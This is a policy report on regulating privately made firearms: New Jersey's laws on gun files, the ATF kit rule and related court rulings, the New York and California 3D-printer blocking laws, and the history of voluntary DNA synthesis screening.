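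The petition covers both code and the case's transfer from Texas. If the justices agreed with the plaintiffs on the transfer alone, they could send the case back to Texas without addressing the First Amendment. Other courts have begun to use the new test. Blackman and Flores note that two weeks after the February ruling, a federal judge in Florida called it persuasive and refused temporary relief to a company called CTRLPew, whose complaint also lacked the necessary facts.

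### From distribution to possession

On January 12, 2026, New Jersey's governor approved a bill extending the law to possession of the files, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page *Establishes crime of possessing digital instructions to illegally manufacture firearms*. As Giffords summarises the law, an unlicensed person commits the crime only by knowingly possessing the files with the intent to manufacture a firearm. This is narrower than the gun-rights lobby NRA-ILA (2025) had suggested when it objected that the bill would punish simple possession, even by someone who did not know the files were there.

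The New Jersey Office of Legislative Services' *Legislative Fiscal Estimate* gives the maximum penalty as 18 months in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. New Jersey therefore punishes giving someone a file much more severely than keeping one to make a gun, although anyone who then prints the gun commits a second-degree crime.

Other countries differ on whether a person must intend to misuse gun files to be guilty of a crime. New South Wales, in Australia, made it an offence in 2015 to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun, even without a plan to use it. Canada's 2023 firearms law requires proof that the person held such data in order to make or traffic in guns. In the United Kingdom, prosecutors can use a terrorism offence that is not specific to firearms. It covers people who have information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, unless they have a reasonable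 excuse.

| Offence | Must prosecutors prove a plan to make or traffic in guns? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, distributing files (2018) | No | 10 years |
| New Jersey, possessing files (2026) | Yes, a plan to make one | 18 months |
| New South Wales, possessing a blueprint (2015) | No | 14 years |
| Canada, possessing computer data (2023) | Yes | 10 years |
| United Kingdom, Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | No | 15 years |

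Unlike a ban on distribution, a possession offence applies to copies already in circulation. If police find the file on a suspect's computer, they don't need to work out who supplied it or where that supplier lives. Without an intent requirement, however, the offence also covers collectors, researchers and journalists. Requiring intent protects them but makes the offence hard to prove from a file alone.

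### Charges over a file and charges over a gun

The plaintiffs in the New Jersey case sued before anyone had charged them with a crime, and the Third Circuit's opinion mentions no prosecutions for distributing files. The judges had no need to list other cases, so the best-known test of the statute provides very little evidence about how often prosecutors enforce it.

A ban on gun files can prevent harm directly only if police act on a file before anyone has made a weapon, or if the ban deters people from sharing files. In other cases, police find a printed gun, search the owner's computer and add a charge for the files on it. That charge adds little when police can show who made the gun, because New Jersey already treats printing a gun without a licence as a second-degree crime. Judging whether the ban works would therefore require separating these two kinds of prosecution.

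The first kind is likely to be rarer. Sending a file leaves nothing for a neighbour or patrol officer to notice, and under the 2026 possession law prosecutors must also prove that the owner meant to make a gun. The most obvious proof would be a half-finished weapon or messages about building one. The New Jersey Office of Legislative Services called the likely revenue from fines under that law "indeterminate" and added that the state has historically had limited success in collecting fines.

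## Regulating gun parts kits as firearms

A ghost gun is a privately made firearm without a serial number. Printing from a file is only one way to make one. The first ghost guns that American police identified among crime guns were typically pistols built from parts kits, according to *Privately Made Firearms*, a report chapter from the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). In 2022 ATF adopted a rule that treats some of these kits, and some unfinished frames, as firearms. The rule controls physical parts rather than designs, and it binds the companies that sell those parts.

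### What the 2022 rule requires

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, after the assassinations of Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King, partly because criminals could buy largely untraceable guns by mail. The Act requires gun businesses to have a federal licence, keep sales records and run background checks on private buyers. Businesses that make or import guns must also mark each one with a serial number. When police find a gun at a crime scene, they can use the serial number and sales records to trace it to the business that sold it and to the buyer.

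All of these duties apply only to firearms. The Act's definition covers any weapon that can fire, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to do so, as well as the weapon's frame or receiver. Some companies argued that their kits were not yet firearms, so they sold them without licences, serial numbers, records or background checks.

ATF's *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022) rejected that position. Since August 24, 2022, a kit has counted as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and so has an unfinished frame that someone can readily make into a working one. ATF judges "readily" by factors such as the time, skill and equipment needed to finish the product. The rule does not cover raw material, such as an unformed block of metal.

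A company that sells a covered kit must get a licence, put a serial number on the frame, run a background check on the buyer and record the sale. It must keep its records for as long as it stays in business, whereas dealers could previously destroy them after 20 years. ATF estimated that the whole rule would cost $14.3 million a year.

ATF had another reason for rewriting the definition. The old one described a frame or receiver as a single part that housed several components, but most modern guns divide those components between parts. Some courts had applied the old wording strictly, and ATF warned that if other courts did the same, as many as 90% of the guns in the country might have no regulated frame or receiver.

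The rule leaves most private gun-making alone, and people who make guns for their own use do not have to mark them. A licensed dealer who takes such a gun into stock must mark it within seven days, according to ATF's *Summary of Final Rule 2021R-05F*, but no dealer has to accept one. ATF therefore mainly controls the sale of kits. A kit seller is easier to regulate than the publisher of a file because the seller has to make and ship every kit.

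### The Supreme Court's reading of "weapon"

Manufacturers and gun owners sued before the rule took effect, arguing that the 1968 Act never covers a kit or an unfinished frame. A federal court in Texas agreed and threw out the rule in 2023, and the Fifth Circuit largely upheld that decision. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion used one example, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" pistol kit. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit before built a gun from it in 21 minutes. To count as a firearm under this part of the Act, the kit had to be a "weapon" and be at least readily convertible into something that fires.

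Gorsuch began with how people name manufactured objects. A word such as "table" identifies a thing by its purpose, so people can say they bought a table at IKEA while the pieces are still in the box. The gun kit likewise contained every necessary part, and its purpose was obvious.

The Act supported this reading. It lists a starter gun, which fires blanks at sporting events, as a weapon, even though someone has to alter it before it can fire a bullet. Congress must therefore have meant "weapon" to include some unfinished weapons. Gorsuch also used the starter gun to judge what counts as "readily". A person without special knowledge can convert one in less than an hour, and the kit took no more time or skill.

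He reasoned similarly about unfinished frames. The Act requires a serial number on the frame or receiver of every firearm, including some incomplete weapons, so the word "frame" must sometimes mean an unfinished frame. ATF had regulated some unfinished frames for decades, and the plaintiffs said they had no "quarrel" with that earlier practice.

The majority decided only whether the Act covers at least some kits. The plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole rather than its use against a particular product. They claimed that the Act never covers a kit, so the government needed only one kit that it does cover. Gorsuch acknowledged that some kits may be too incomplete to count, but he did not say where the line falls. He compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap.

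He also did not decide how much weight ATF may give the tools and instructions that come with an unfinished frame. Under the rule, ATF may consider a seller's guides and marketing materials. The same piece of metal could therefore be unregulated when sold alone but a firearm under the Act when sold with a guide to finishing it. Anyone could still publish the guide itself.

### The dissents

Justice Clarence Thomas argued that a kit is not a weapon until someone has finished it. He distinguished it from a rifle taken apart for cleaning, which already has a working frame or receiver. In his view, Congress had written in the starter gun by name as an exception, so its inclusion did not show that the law covered other unfinished objects.

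Thomas also relied on the law's history. A 1938 statute had regulated "any part or parts" of a gun, and in 1968 Congress replaced those words with a short list in which the frame or receiver is the only basic gun part. The phrase about ready conversion appears in the clause on weapons but not in the clause on frames. ATF had made that point in court a few years earlier, before it changed its position. If the Act was still ambiguous, he would have applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the person it would punish.

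His argument is stronger for frames sold separately than for complete kits, because Congress applied the words about conversion to weapons but not to frames. The majority answered it partly with ATF's long practice and the plaintiffs' concession, so the government could find it harder to win a challenge over a particular unfinished frame.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the Act covers the nearly finished products in the majority's examples. He dissented because the Court required the plaintiffs to show that the rule was invalid in every case, although the two sides had barely argued whether that test suits a challenge to an agency's rule.

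Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but warned that a seller acting in good faith might not know whether a product is covered. Prosecutors must prove for most violations that the seller knew the conduct was illegal, but for a missed background check they need only prove that the seller knew the facts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that a seller in doubt can ask ATF to classify a product. That helps only if ATF answers promptly, and Defense Distributed once waited nearly two years for a similar ruling from the State Department.

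### Review and a new constitutional challenge

The Trump administration had not proposed changing the rule by May 2026. In April, ATF released 34 notices of new or proposed regulations after a presidential order on protecting Second Amendment rights, and ATF (2026) described them as the first in a series. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* said the agency was still reviewing more technically difficult rules, including this one, and would publish a proposal if it decided changes were needed.

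In August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor found the rule's provisions on kits and unfinished frames unconstitutional in the same Texas case. He ruled for the government on the remaining claims under administrative law, according to The Hayride's *Judge sides with Defense Distributed over gun 'frame or receiver' rules* (2026). The plaintiffs included the Second Amendment Foundation and Defense Distributed, which also sells unfinished gun parts.

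O'Connor held that the provisions violate the Second Amendment because they restrict access to parts that people need to make or repair their own guns. The government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder as precedents. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), he answered that those laws dealt with explosions and defective products, whereas ATF wanted to trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them.

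O'Connor also found the provisions too vague. ATF weighs eight factors to decide whether someone can readily finish a part, and it may consider others. He concluded that a reader cannot tell when a "hunk of metal or plastic" becomes a firearm. In the New Jersey case, Judge Krause had left similar borderline cases to juries because the statute made clear what prosecutors had to prove, which O'Connor thought the 2022 rule failed to do.

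Eric Tirschwell of Everytown Law called the decision "egregiously wrong" and said he expected the Justice Department to appeal. He argued that the Supreme Court had already applied the Act to most kits that had been on the market. Gorsuch's opinion supports applying the Act to kits that are easy to finish, but it concerns what Congress authorised and does not address the Second Amendment or vagueness. The government had avoided most of the free speech problem by controlling a material instead of a design, but it then faced a dispute about the right to bear arms.

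The order's practical effect is small so far. *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun* (Schwaar, 2026) stresses that it protects only Defense Distributed, the foundation and its present and future members, and only for certain Defense Distributed products. Other sellers must still follow the rule, and state laws still apply. But some of those sellers' customers may be able to switch to Defense Distributed.

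### What the recovery figures count

When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it. According to the Justice Department, police submitted 92,702 suspected privately made guns for tracing from 2017 through 2023. The annual number rose from 1,629 to 27,490 over those years. The department also reported that nearly 1,700 homicides were connected to these guns.

These guns still made up only 5.4% of all guns traced in 2023 and 3.2% over the seven years, by Weingarten's (2025) calculation in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, an article on a gun-rights website. He linked them to 1.5% of gun homicides in that seven-year period. The true share of homicides is probably higher, since police usually have to recover a gun before they can tell that it was privately made.

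The figures count only the guns that police found, recognised as privately made and reported, not all those in circulation. A police department has little reason to request a trace on a gun without a serial number, and the government told the Supreme Court that such traces had been "almost entirely futile". The count would have risen as more departments learned to recognise and report these guns, even if criminals were using no more of them. This probably explains part of the seventeenfold rise, but the totals do not show how much.

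### Whether the rule reduced unserialised guns

Recoveries were still rising after the rule took effect. Police submitted more than 19,000 suspected privately made guns in 2021, the last full year before the rule, and about 27,000 in 2023. This increase does not show that the rule failed, because people kept the kits and guns they had already bought, and police may recover a gun years after its sale. The figures also cover only the rule's first 16 months, when it was being challenged in court.

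California's more recent numbers are more encouraging. The state reports 17% fewer unserialised crime guns in 2025 and 37% fewer since 2021. But the comparison with 2021 starts before the federal rule existed, so some of that decline may have preceded the rule. State laws passed in these years and lawsuits against kit sellers could also have reduced sales.

Gun crime was also falling generally, so the share of recovered guns without serial numbers is more informative than the count. If police in a city recover 1,000 guns one year, 100 of them unserialised, and 800 a few years later, 80 of them unserialised, the number of unserialised guns has fallen by 20% but their share is still one in ten. That decline is no evidence that a rule on kits had any effect.

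A better test would compare states that already required serial numbers on kits before August 2022, where the federal rule changed little, with states that had no such laws, where it changed a great deal. If the unserialised share then fell faster in the states without such laws, and reporting habits had changed equally in both groups, the federal rule would be the most likely cause. California's figures alone cannot show this, because they come from one state where several things changed at once.

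Researchers could also measure the rule's more direct effects, such as how many would-be kit buyers failed a background check and how often police used the serial number on a kit-built gun to find its buyer. These counts would show whether the rule was working as ATF intended, though they would not prove that violence had fallen.

### From kits to printed guns

Substitution is a particular risk here because the rule covers kits but leaves other ways of making a gun open. TechSpot reports ATF's position that people may still 3D-print a gun for themselves if metal detectors can pick it up. Someone who can no longer buy a kit without a background check could print a gun instead.

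ATF describes the market for privately made guns as "rapidly evolving" and says that the ones police found at first were kit-built pistols. This suggests that the mix has since changed, but it does not show how many people switched or whether the rule was the reason. The national total cannot show this either, because it combines kit-built and printed guns.

Separate counts of kit-built and printed guns would help show how much people have switched from one to the other. For example, a city's police might recover 100 kit-built guns and 10 printed ones in one year, and 40 of each in a later year. Kit-built guns would have fallen by 60 and printed guns risen by 30. If everyone behind the increase would otherwise have used a kit, substitution cancelled half of the reduction. But some of them might have taken up printing anyway as printers improved, in which case substitution cancelled less than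 half and the rule achieved more.

How much substitution weakens a rule on kits also depends on who switches to printing. A beginner could build a gun from the Polymer80 kit in half an hour, whereas printing one requires a machine and more patience. The rule is therefore more likely to stop an impulsive or unskilled buyer than a determined one. New York and California have since tried to prevent gun printing by requiring 3D printers to block gun parts.

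## New York and California require 3D printers to block gun parts

In 2026 New York and California became the first states to pass laws requiring 3D printers to block the printing of guns. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on May 27. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's on September 26, as his office announced in *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026). Both laws ban the sale of printers that lack a built-in check for gun designs. Neither ban has taken effect, and each can do so only if such a check is found to be feasible.

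California already prohibited people from printing guns without a state manufacturer's licence, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (2023). That prohibition works only if people obey it or police catch them. A printer that blocks gun parts could also stop someone willing to break the law. A state can find printer manufacturers and shops more easily than it can find everyone who owns a printer.

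### New York's law

New York put its printer rules in a budget bill, which passed the Assembly 93 to 47 and the Senate 39 to 22, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The bill also covered car insurance, drones and immigration enforcement, so the votes are weak evidence of support for the printer rules. Another provision made it a felony to manufacture a ghost gun, or to distribute gun-printing code without gunsmith and federal firearms licences, as the law student Farrar explains in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

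*Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) allows a printer to start a job only after a program has checked the file for guns and illegal gun parts and cleared it. Those parts are unfinished frames and receivers, major gun components, and devices that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The rule also covers machines that cut material away, such as computer-controlled milling machines.

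A working group will recommend how well the check must perform. Two state agencies and the State University of New York had 90 days to convene it, with experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, digital security and firearms regulation. The group then has a year to make its recommendations, and the state has nine months to turn them into rules. The sales ban begins one year after that, around the middle of 2029 if everyone takes the full time allowed.

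The group may instead report that the technology is not feasible. The state then does not have to write any rules until the group changes its mind, and the law sets no date for the group to reconsider.

New York may also build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers. The state must protect this library from misuse. A leak would release a large collection of files that New York has just made it a felony to distribute.

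*Three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) allows only one exemption from its sales ban. A buyer who holds both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence can get an unblocked printer if the attorney general approves the purchase. There is no exemption for schools, factories or film studios.

The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales and make the seller return the money. Anyone harmed by a violation can also sue. The law adds a $5,000 penalty for each product sold unlawfully, but only when a "gun industry member" sells a "qualified product". *Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2026) limits those terms to businesses and products connected with firearms, ammunition, gun parts and gun code, and does not mention printers. On a plain reading, an electronics shop that sold an unblocked printer would not owe the $5,000.

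### California's law

California's law, AB 2047, leaves the first step to ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. By July 1, 2027, the state's Department of Justice must start checking every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking 3D printers from making guns. The law's next steps follow only if ASTM has done so and the standard demonstrates that the technology is feasible, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026).

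The department would then have two years to set minimum requirements. It could depart from ASTM's standard or borrow from another state's, so New York's rules might influence California's. The sales ban would begin a year after the department published its requirements. If the department found a suitable standard in mid-2027 and took the full two years, the ban would start in mid-2030. If it found one in mid-2029, the ban could start as late as mid-2032.

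If ASTM has published nothing by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking. The law would then remain in force but have no practical effect on printer sales. Kerry Stevenson, who covers the industry for the website Fabbaloo, argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) that ASTM will never issue a standard because reliable detection is impossible.

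A California printer would have to check each file for guns and machine gun conversion devices. The law exempts printers that only make props for the entertainment industry, and the department can add other exemptions.

California's law is broader than press coverage and supporters have described. Once the ban starts, it will be unlawful to sell any printer that lacks blocking technology, with no exception for used machines or industrial models. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reported that existing machines are exempt, and Everytown for Gun Safety describes the law as focusing on future sales of consumer printers. Owners can keep the printers they have, but a hobbyist who sold an old one would apparently be breaking the law unless the department made an exception.

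The enacted text states no penalty for any of this. The bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that an earlier version was much stricter. That version would have started the sales ban on December 1, 2029, allowed lawsuits against sellers, and made it a crime to disable the block in order to make guns. Manufacturers would also have had to confirm that each model complied, which would have led to the official list of approved printers described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Legislators removed the fixed date, the lawsuits and the new crime before they passed the bill, and left the department to decide whether manufacturers must certify their printers.

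### How a printer could recognise a gun part

Neither law prescribes a method. The most likely one is shape matching, which Lieb (2026) describes in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, an Associated Press report. A program would compare features of the submitted design, such as its dimensions and the arrangement of its surfaces, with those of known gun parts in a library. If the design was similar enough to one of them, the printer would refuse the job. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph.

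Someone has to decide how similar a design must be to a known gun part before the printer blocks it. Lowering that threshold catches more gun parts but also blocks more harmless objects. Suppose the whistle town from the start of this report required printers to check designs against a library of common whistles. Blocking anything roughly similar would also block flutes and pen caps, while blocking only close matches would let through a whistle shaped like an owl.

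Gun parts present the same difficulty. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Lieb that harmless pipes and wall hooks can look like gun parts. Stevenson gives the example of a model of a hand drill, which somewhat resembles a gun. A larger library would help a program recognise more gun designs, but would not help it distinguish a gun part from a harmless object with nearly the same shape. The danger depends on what the owner plans to do with the object, and the file may contain no information about that.

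A DNA supplier that receives a worrying order can ask the customer what it is for, but a printer has only the file and may receive the parts of an object one at a time. Neither law gives users a way to appeal a refusal, although the detailed rules could add one.

### Why a small error rate produces many false alarms

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, because so few print jobs are for guns. Nobody has published error rates for a working printer block, so the figures here are invented to show the arithmetic.

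Suppose people in a state print 1,000,000 objects, of which 100 are gun parts. A detector catches 95% of the gun parts, so it blocks 95 and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 objects, or about 10,000. The table compares this detector with one that catches just as many gun parts but wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless objects.

| Harmless jobs wrongly flagged | Gun parts blocked | Gun parts missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
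|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 5 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 5 | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The second detector wrongly flags a hundredth as many harmless jobs, yet about half of its alarms are false. If only 10 of the million jobs were gun parts, about 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. The second detector has to be a better program, because just making the first one's threshold stricter would normally let more gun parts through.

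At a school that prints 500 objects a year, the first detector would wrongly refuse about five a year, and the second about one every 20 years. Real errors would be less evenly spread, so someone who prints pipe fittings for a living might have prints refused constantly, while someone who prints toy animals might never have one refused.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how easily someone can correct it. An airport security guard can open a suspicious bag and let the passenger through a minute later. Under these laws, the printer does not print, and a wrong refusal stands unless the manufacturer or the rules provide a way to correct it.

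### The banknote precedent

Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, supports New York's law. He told ABC7 New York that 3D printers would be "limited in the same way" as commercial printers, which will not print US currency (*New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026). Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes, and most owners have never had reason to notice. The precedent shows that manufacturers can build a narrow restriction into a general-purpose machine without making it less useful.

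Banknotes, however, are much easier to recognise than gun parts. A country has only a few current designs, and its central bank can print machine-readable marks on them. Very few ordinary documents look like money, so false alarms are rare. A forger also cannot change a note's appearance much, because nobody will accept a note that doesn't look real.

A gun part only has to work, so its designer can choose among many shapes. Nobody adds a mark to help printers recognise it, and many harmless objects look similar. The comparison fits best when someone prints a well-known gun file unchanged, because the program can then look for a near-exact copy, and worst when the design is new.

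### Whether the block would stop anyone

Supporters mostly argue that the block would stop people who want an easy way to get a gun. Samuel Levy of Everytown told Lieb that 3D printing is "the new frontier of the fight against ghost guns". Gun safety advocates point to children and people with felony convictions, who cannot legally buy a gun but might be able to print one. Everytown for Gun Safety's *NEW YORK SHUTS DOWN THE 'PLASTIC PIPELINE'* (2026) also presents the printer rule as a way to fight homemade machine guns. The sponsor of California's bill cited Everytown's analysis of guns recovered in twenty cities to support it, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026).

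Farrar calls this a bet on friction, meaning that a small obstacle will deter most people who would otherwise try. Washington state made a similar argument about gun files in 2018. The argument is stronger for printers in one respect, because getting around a printer's block requires a different design or machine, while searching another website for a file takes seconds.

Critics reply that the people most likely to misuse a printed gun will make that effort. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, accepts the goal but expects the method to fail. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026), he compares the method to digital rights management, software meant to stop people from copying films and music. In both cases, he argues, a company tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing that its user wants it to do. EFF adds that people who intend to print guns can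 use equipment that the sales ban does not cover.

The printing industry is not united against the legislation. ABC7 New York reported that printer manufacturers helped develop New York's law. Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the legislation in both states, but he also said "it's not going to work" and called it more of a political statement. Industry support is therefore weak evidence that the technology works.

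Companies that sell matching software are more confident. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops it, told Lieb that geometric search is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". Physna would profit from a requirement to use such software, but the claim may still be true of the usual use of geometric search, in which an engineer searches a parts catalogue for similar shapes and can ignore bad matches. That would not show that the software is ready to block gun parts, because it would have to screen every print job with very few mistakes and no engineer to check the matches.

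Even a perfect detector would work only on printers that have one. The world had about 30,000 3D printers in 2012 and now has more than 3 million, according to Decker, and people will buy many more before either ban begins. If owners replaced a fifth of the remaining older machines each year (an invented rate), a third would still be in use five years after the ban started. The block would therefore first affect first-time buyers, who are also the people friction is most likely to deter. Experienced hobbyists could keep using the printers they already own.

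### Costs for lawful users

EFF also objects to the effect on people who have no interest in guns. *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) describes the New York law as a mandate for surveillance and censorship. *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (EFF, 2026) calls printing guns rare, impractical and already illegal, and argues that California's bill threatens the privacy and rights of everyone else who uses a printer.

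The word "surveillance" is partly accurate, because both laws require a program to examine every print job, but neither requires anyone to report a refused job to the police. How much privacy users lose will depend on where the program runs. If the printer sends each file to a company's server, the company could see unpublished inventions and private artwork. If the check runs inside the printer, the designs can stay there, but the manufacturer has to update every machine as new gun designs appear.

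Legislators could also use this technology to block other objects. Farrar reports no current plans to do so, but notes that free-speech advocates worry about blocks on protest symbols, replacement parts and fan art of copyrighted characters. One of her examples is the 3D-printed whistles people used at demonstrations against the US immigration agency ICE. Once every printer compares designs with a library, blocking a new category requires little more than adding files and changing the rules.

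Sellers and buyers would face practical problems too. EFF warned in April, before New York finished its law, that shops might stop stocking printers because of the legal risk, leaving rural customers with fewer models. Earlier in the debate, Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* relayed a warning from the electronics company Adafruit about the effect on schools, libraries, hospitals and small businesses. The severity of these problems depends heavily on the false alarm rate. A hospital could probably tolerate a wrong refusal every few years, but not every week.

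John Commerford, who runs the NRA's lobbying arm, told Lieb that such measures restrict only people who obey the law, and that making guns at home is a constitutionally protected tradition. A printer rule leaves people free to publish and read gun files, so it should raise fewer free speech problems than New Jersey's ban on distributing them. It could still face a Second Amendment challenge. Judge O'Connor had already accepted a similar argument about access to gun parts when he ruled against the federal rule on kits in August 2026.

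### What states could measure after 2029

Neither law has produced results, because no printer has to carry the block yet. The first useful evidence could come from laboratory tests before the sales bans begin. Testers would need gun designs that the software's developers had never seen, because a program that recognises only the files in its own library would do better in a test on those files than in real use. They would also need many ordinary print jobs to measure false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless jobs would average one mistake in a test of 10,000, so measuring that rate reliably would take hundreds of thousands of jobs.

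Once a ban is in force, inspectors could buy printers from shops and online sellers to check whether they comply. Manufacturers could count how many jobs their printers refuse and how many of those refusals were mistakes. Both counts would measure how well the block works, but not whether fewer people are making guns.

To find that out, police would have to count printed guns separately, because the national figures include no such count. When investigators also find the printer, they could record whether it had a working block. If half the printers in New York had one but only a tenth of the printed guns came from those machines, the block would probably be stopping some people from printing guns on them. But some of those people might have switched to older printers, so the state could claim success only if the total number of printed guns also fell.

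Researchers could also compare New York with states that have no such law. However, Bragg hopes that manufacturers will adopt the blocking technology nationwide, and Farrar thinks the size of the two states' markets may lead them to do so. New printers in every state would then have the block, leaving researchers no states without it for comparison. The comparison would be better if New York's ban took effect some time before California's and manufacturers at first added the block only to printers sold in New York.

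## Voluntary screening of DNA orders, 2004 to 2025

The state printer laws have not yet stopped any print jobs, but some companies that make DNA to order have been screening their customers' requests for more than twenty years. No US law required this screening through 2025. The largest suppliers wrote their own rules. Federal officials then issued similar guidance and eventually tried to use research funding to spread screening to the rest of the industry.

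### Why the supplier became the control point

A rule restricting designs, which in this case are genetic sequences, would have come too late. Scientists worked out the sequence of poliovirus in 1981, and anyone can look up the sequences of dangerous organisms in GenBank, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. In 2002 a team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from sequence data and commercially available DNA, without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that one of the scientists described the work as a warning about terrorism.

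Governments could not take those sequences back, just as the State Department could not recall gun files. But a sequence has no effect until someone makes the molecule, and *Safety by design*, a paper on synthetic genomics, notes that only a small number of firms specialise in gene-length DNA. A supplier can examine each order before making the DNA.

A 2007 report from two research institutes and a think tank also set out options for regulating benchtop synthesizers and the scientists who use synthetic DNA. Screening by suppliers attracted the widest support, including from the suppliers. Some biosecurity specialists doubted that screening mattered so much, because building a working pathogen takes hands-on skill as well as DNA, and people can obtain pathogens in other ways.

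### The check on the sequence and the check on the customer

Suppose a university laboratory developing a vaccine orders a gene found in a regulated virus. The supplier's software compares the order with a database and flags it as a possible sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If the supplier belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main trade group for these firms, a human expert reviews the match. The expert can clear the order, ask for more information about the customer or reject it.

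The second check is on the customer. The supplier should confirm every buyer's identity and, if an order is flagged, that the buyer has a legitimate use for the DNA. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives examples of suitable evidence in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), such as publications, grant numbers and the institution's approval of the research. The vaccine laboratory should have little trouble producing these.

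A flag is a reason to ask questions, and the answer is often mundane. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 suppliers and related organisations, most of them consortium members, and found that a large share of flags concerned import or export licences. None of the suppliers gave any customer blanket permission to buy sequences of concern, however well they knew the customer.

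If doubts remain, HHS advises the supplier to refuse the order and report it to the FBI. The federal guidance gives refused customers no right of appeal. Some people asked for one in 2010, but the department declined because suppliers already reserved the right to turn down orders for many reasons. Customers with few publications or little online presence can expect a longer review. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, warn that longer reviews could burden researchers in poorer countries the most.

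### The first software and the consortium

Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test Blackwatch, a program from a Seattle software firm that compared orders with the sequences of pathogens and toxins that the federal government strictly controls. The program did not have to send orders to an outside database, so customers' designs stayed confidential. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that every supplier should screen orders, and that a national clearinghouse should investigate matches and look for related orders at other firms.

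Suppliers soon had their own reasons to screen orders. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to make smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The definition was so broad that it arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that filling an order could help someone commit a serious crime. In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that it had bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA, after consulting scientists about how to keep the hazard low. The newspaper noted that many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all.

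That summer seven firms formed a first consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby for rules they considered sensible. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the group depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In 2009 competition nearly lowered the screening standard. A group of German firms had drafted a code under which human experts would examine possible matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then announced a fully automated alternative that was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Criticism led the two firms to withdraw the plan within months, although nobody could have compelled them to use expert review. In November they joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept that review. According to the founding announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies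 Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five members had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

### Federal guidance and the tie to research money

In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and proposed that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update than a law and did not require a new regulator. HHS published the guidance in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as the first screening guidance from any national government.

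The 2010 guidance recommended both checks but focused on organisms and toxins that US law already controlled. This made some sense, because it would have been odd to restrict the DNA of an organism that anyone could lawfully buy. Some people in the industry thought the guidance was less strict than their firms' existing practices.

The department's 2023 revision extended the guidance to RNA and added advice for resellers, research institutions and manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers. It also recommended that suppliers start screening for harmful sequences from unregulated organisms as soon as practical, though HHS acknowledged that a complete database of such sequences might not exist yet.

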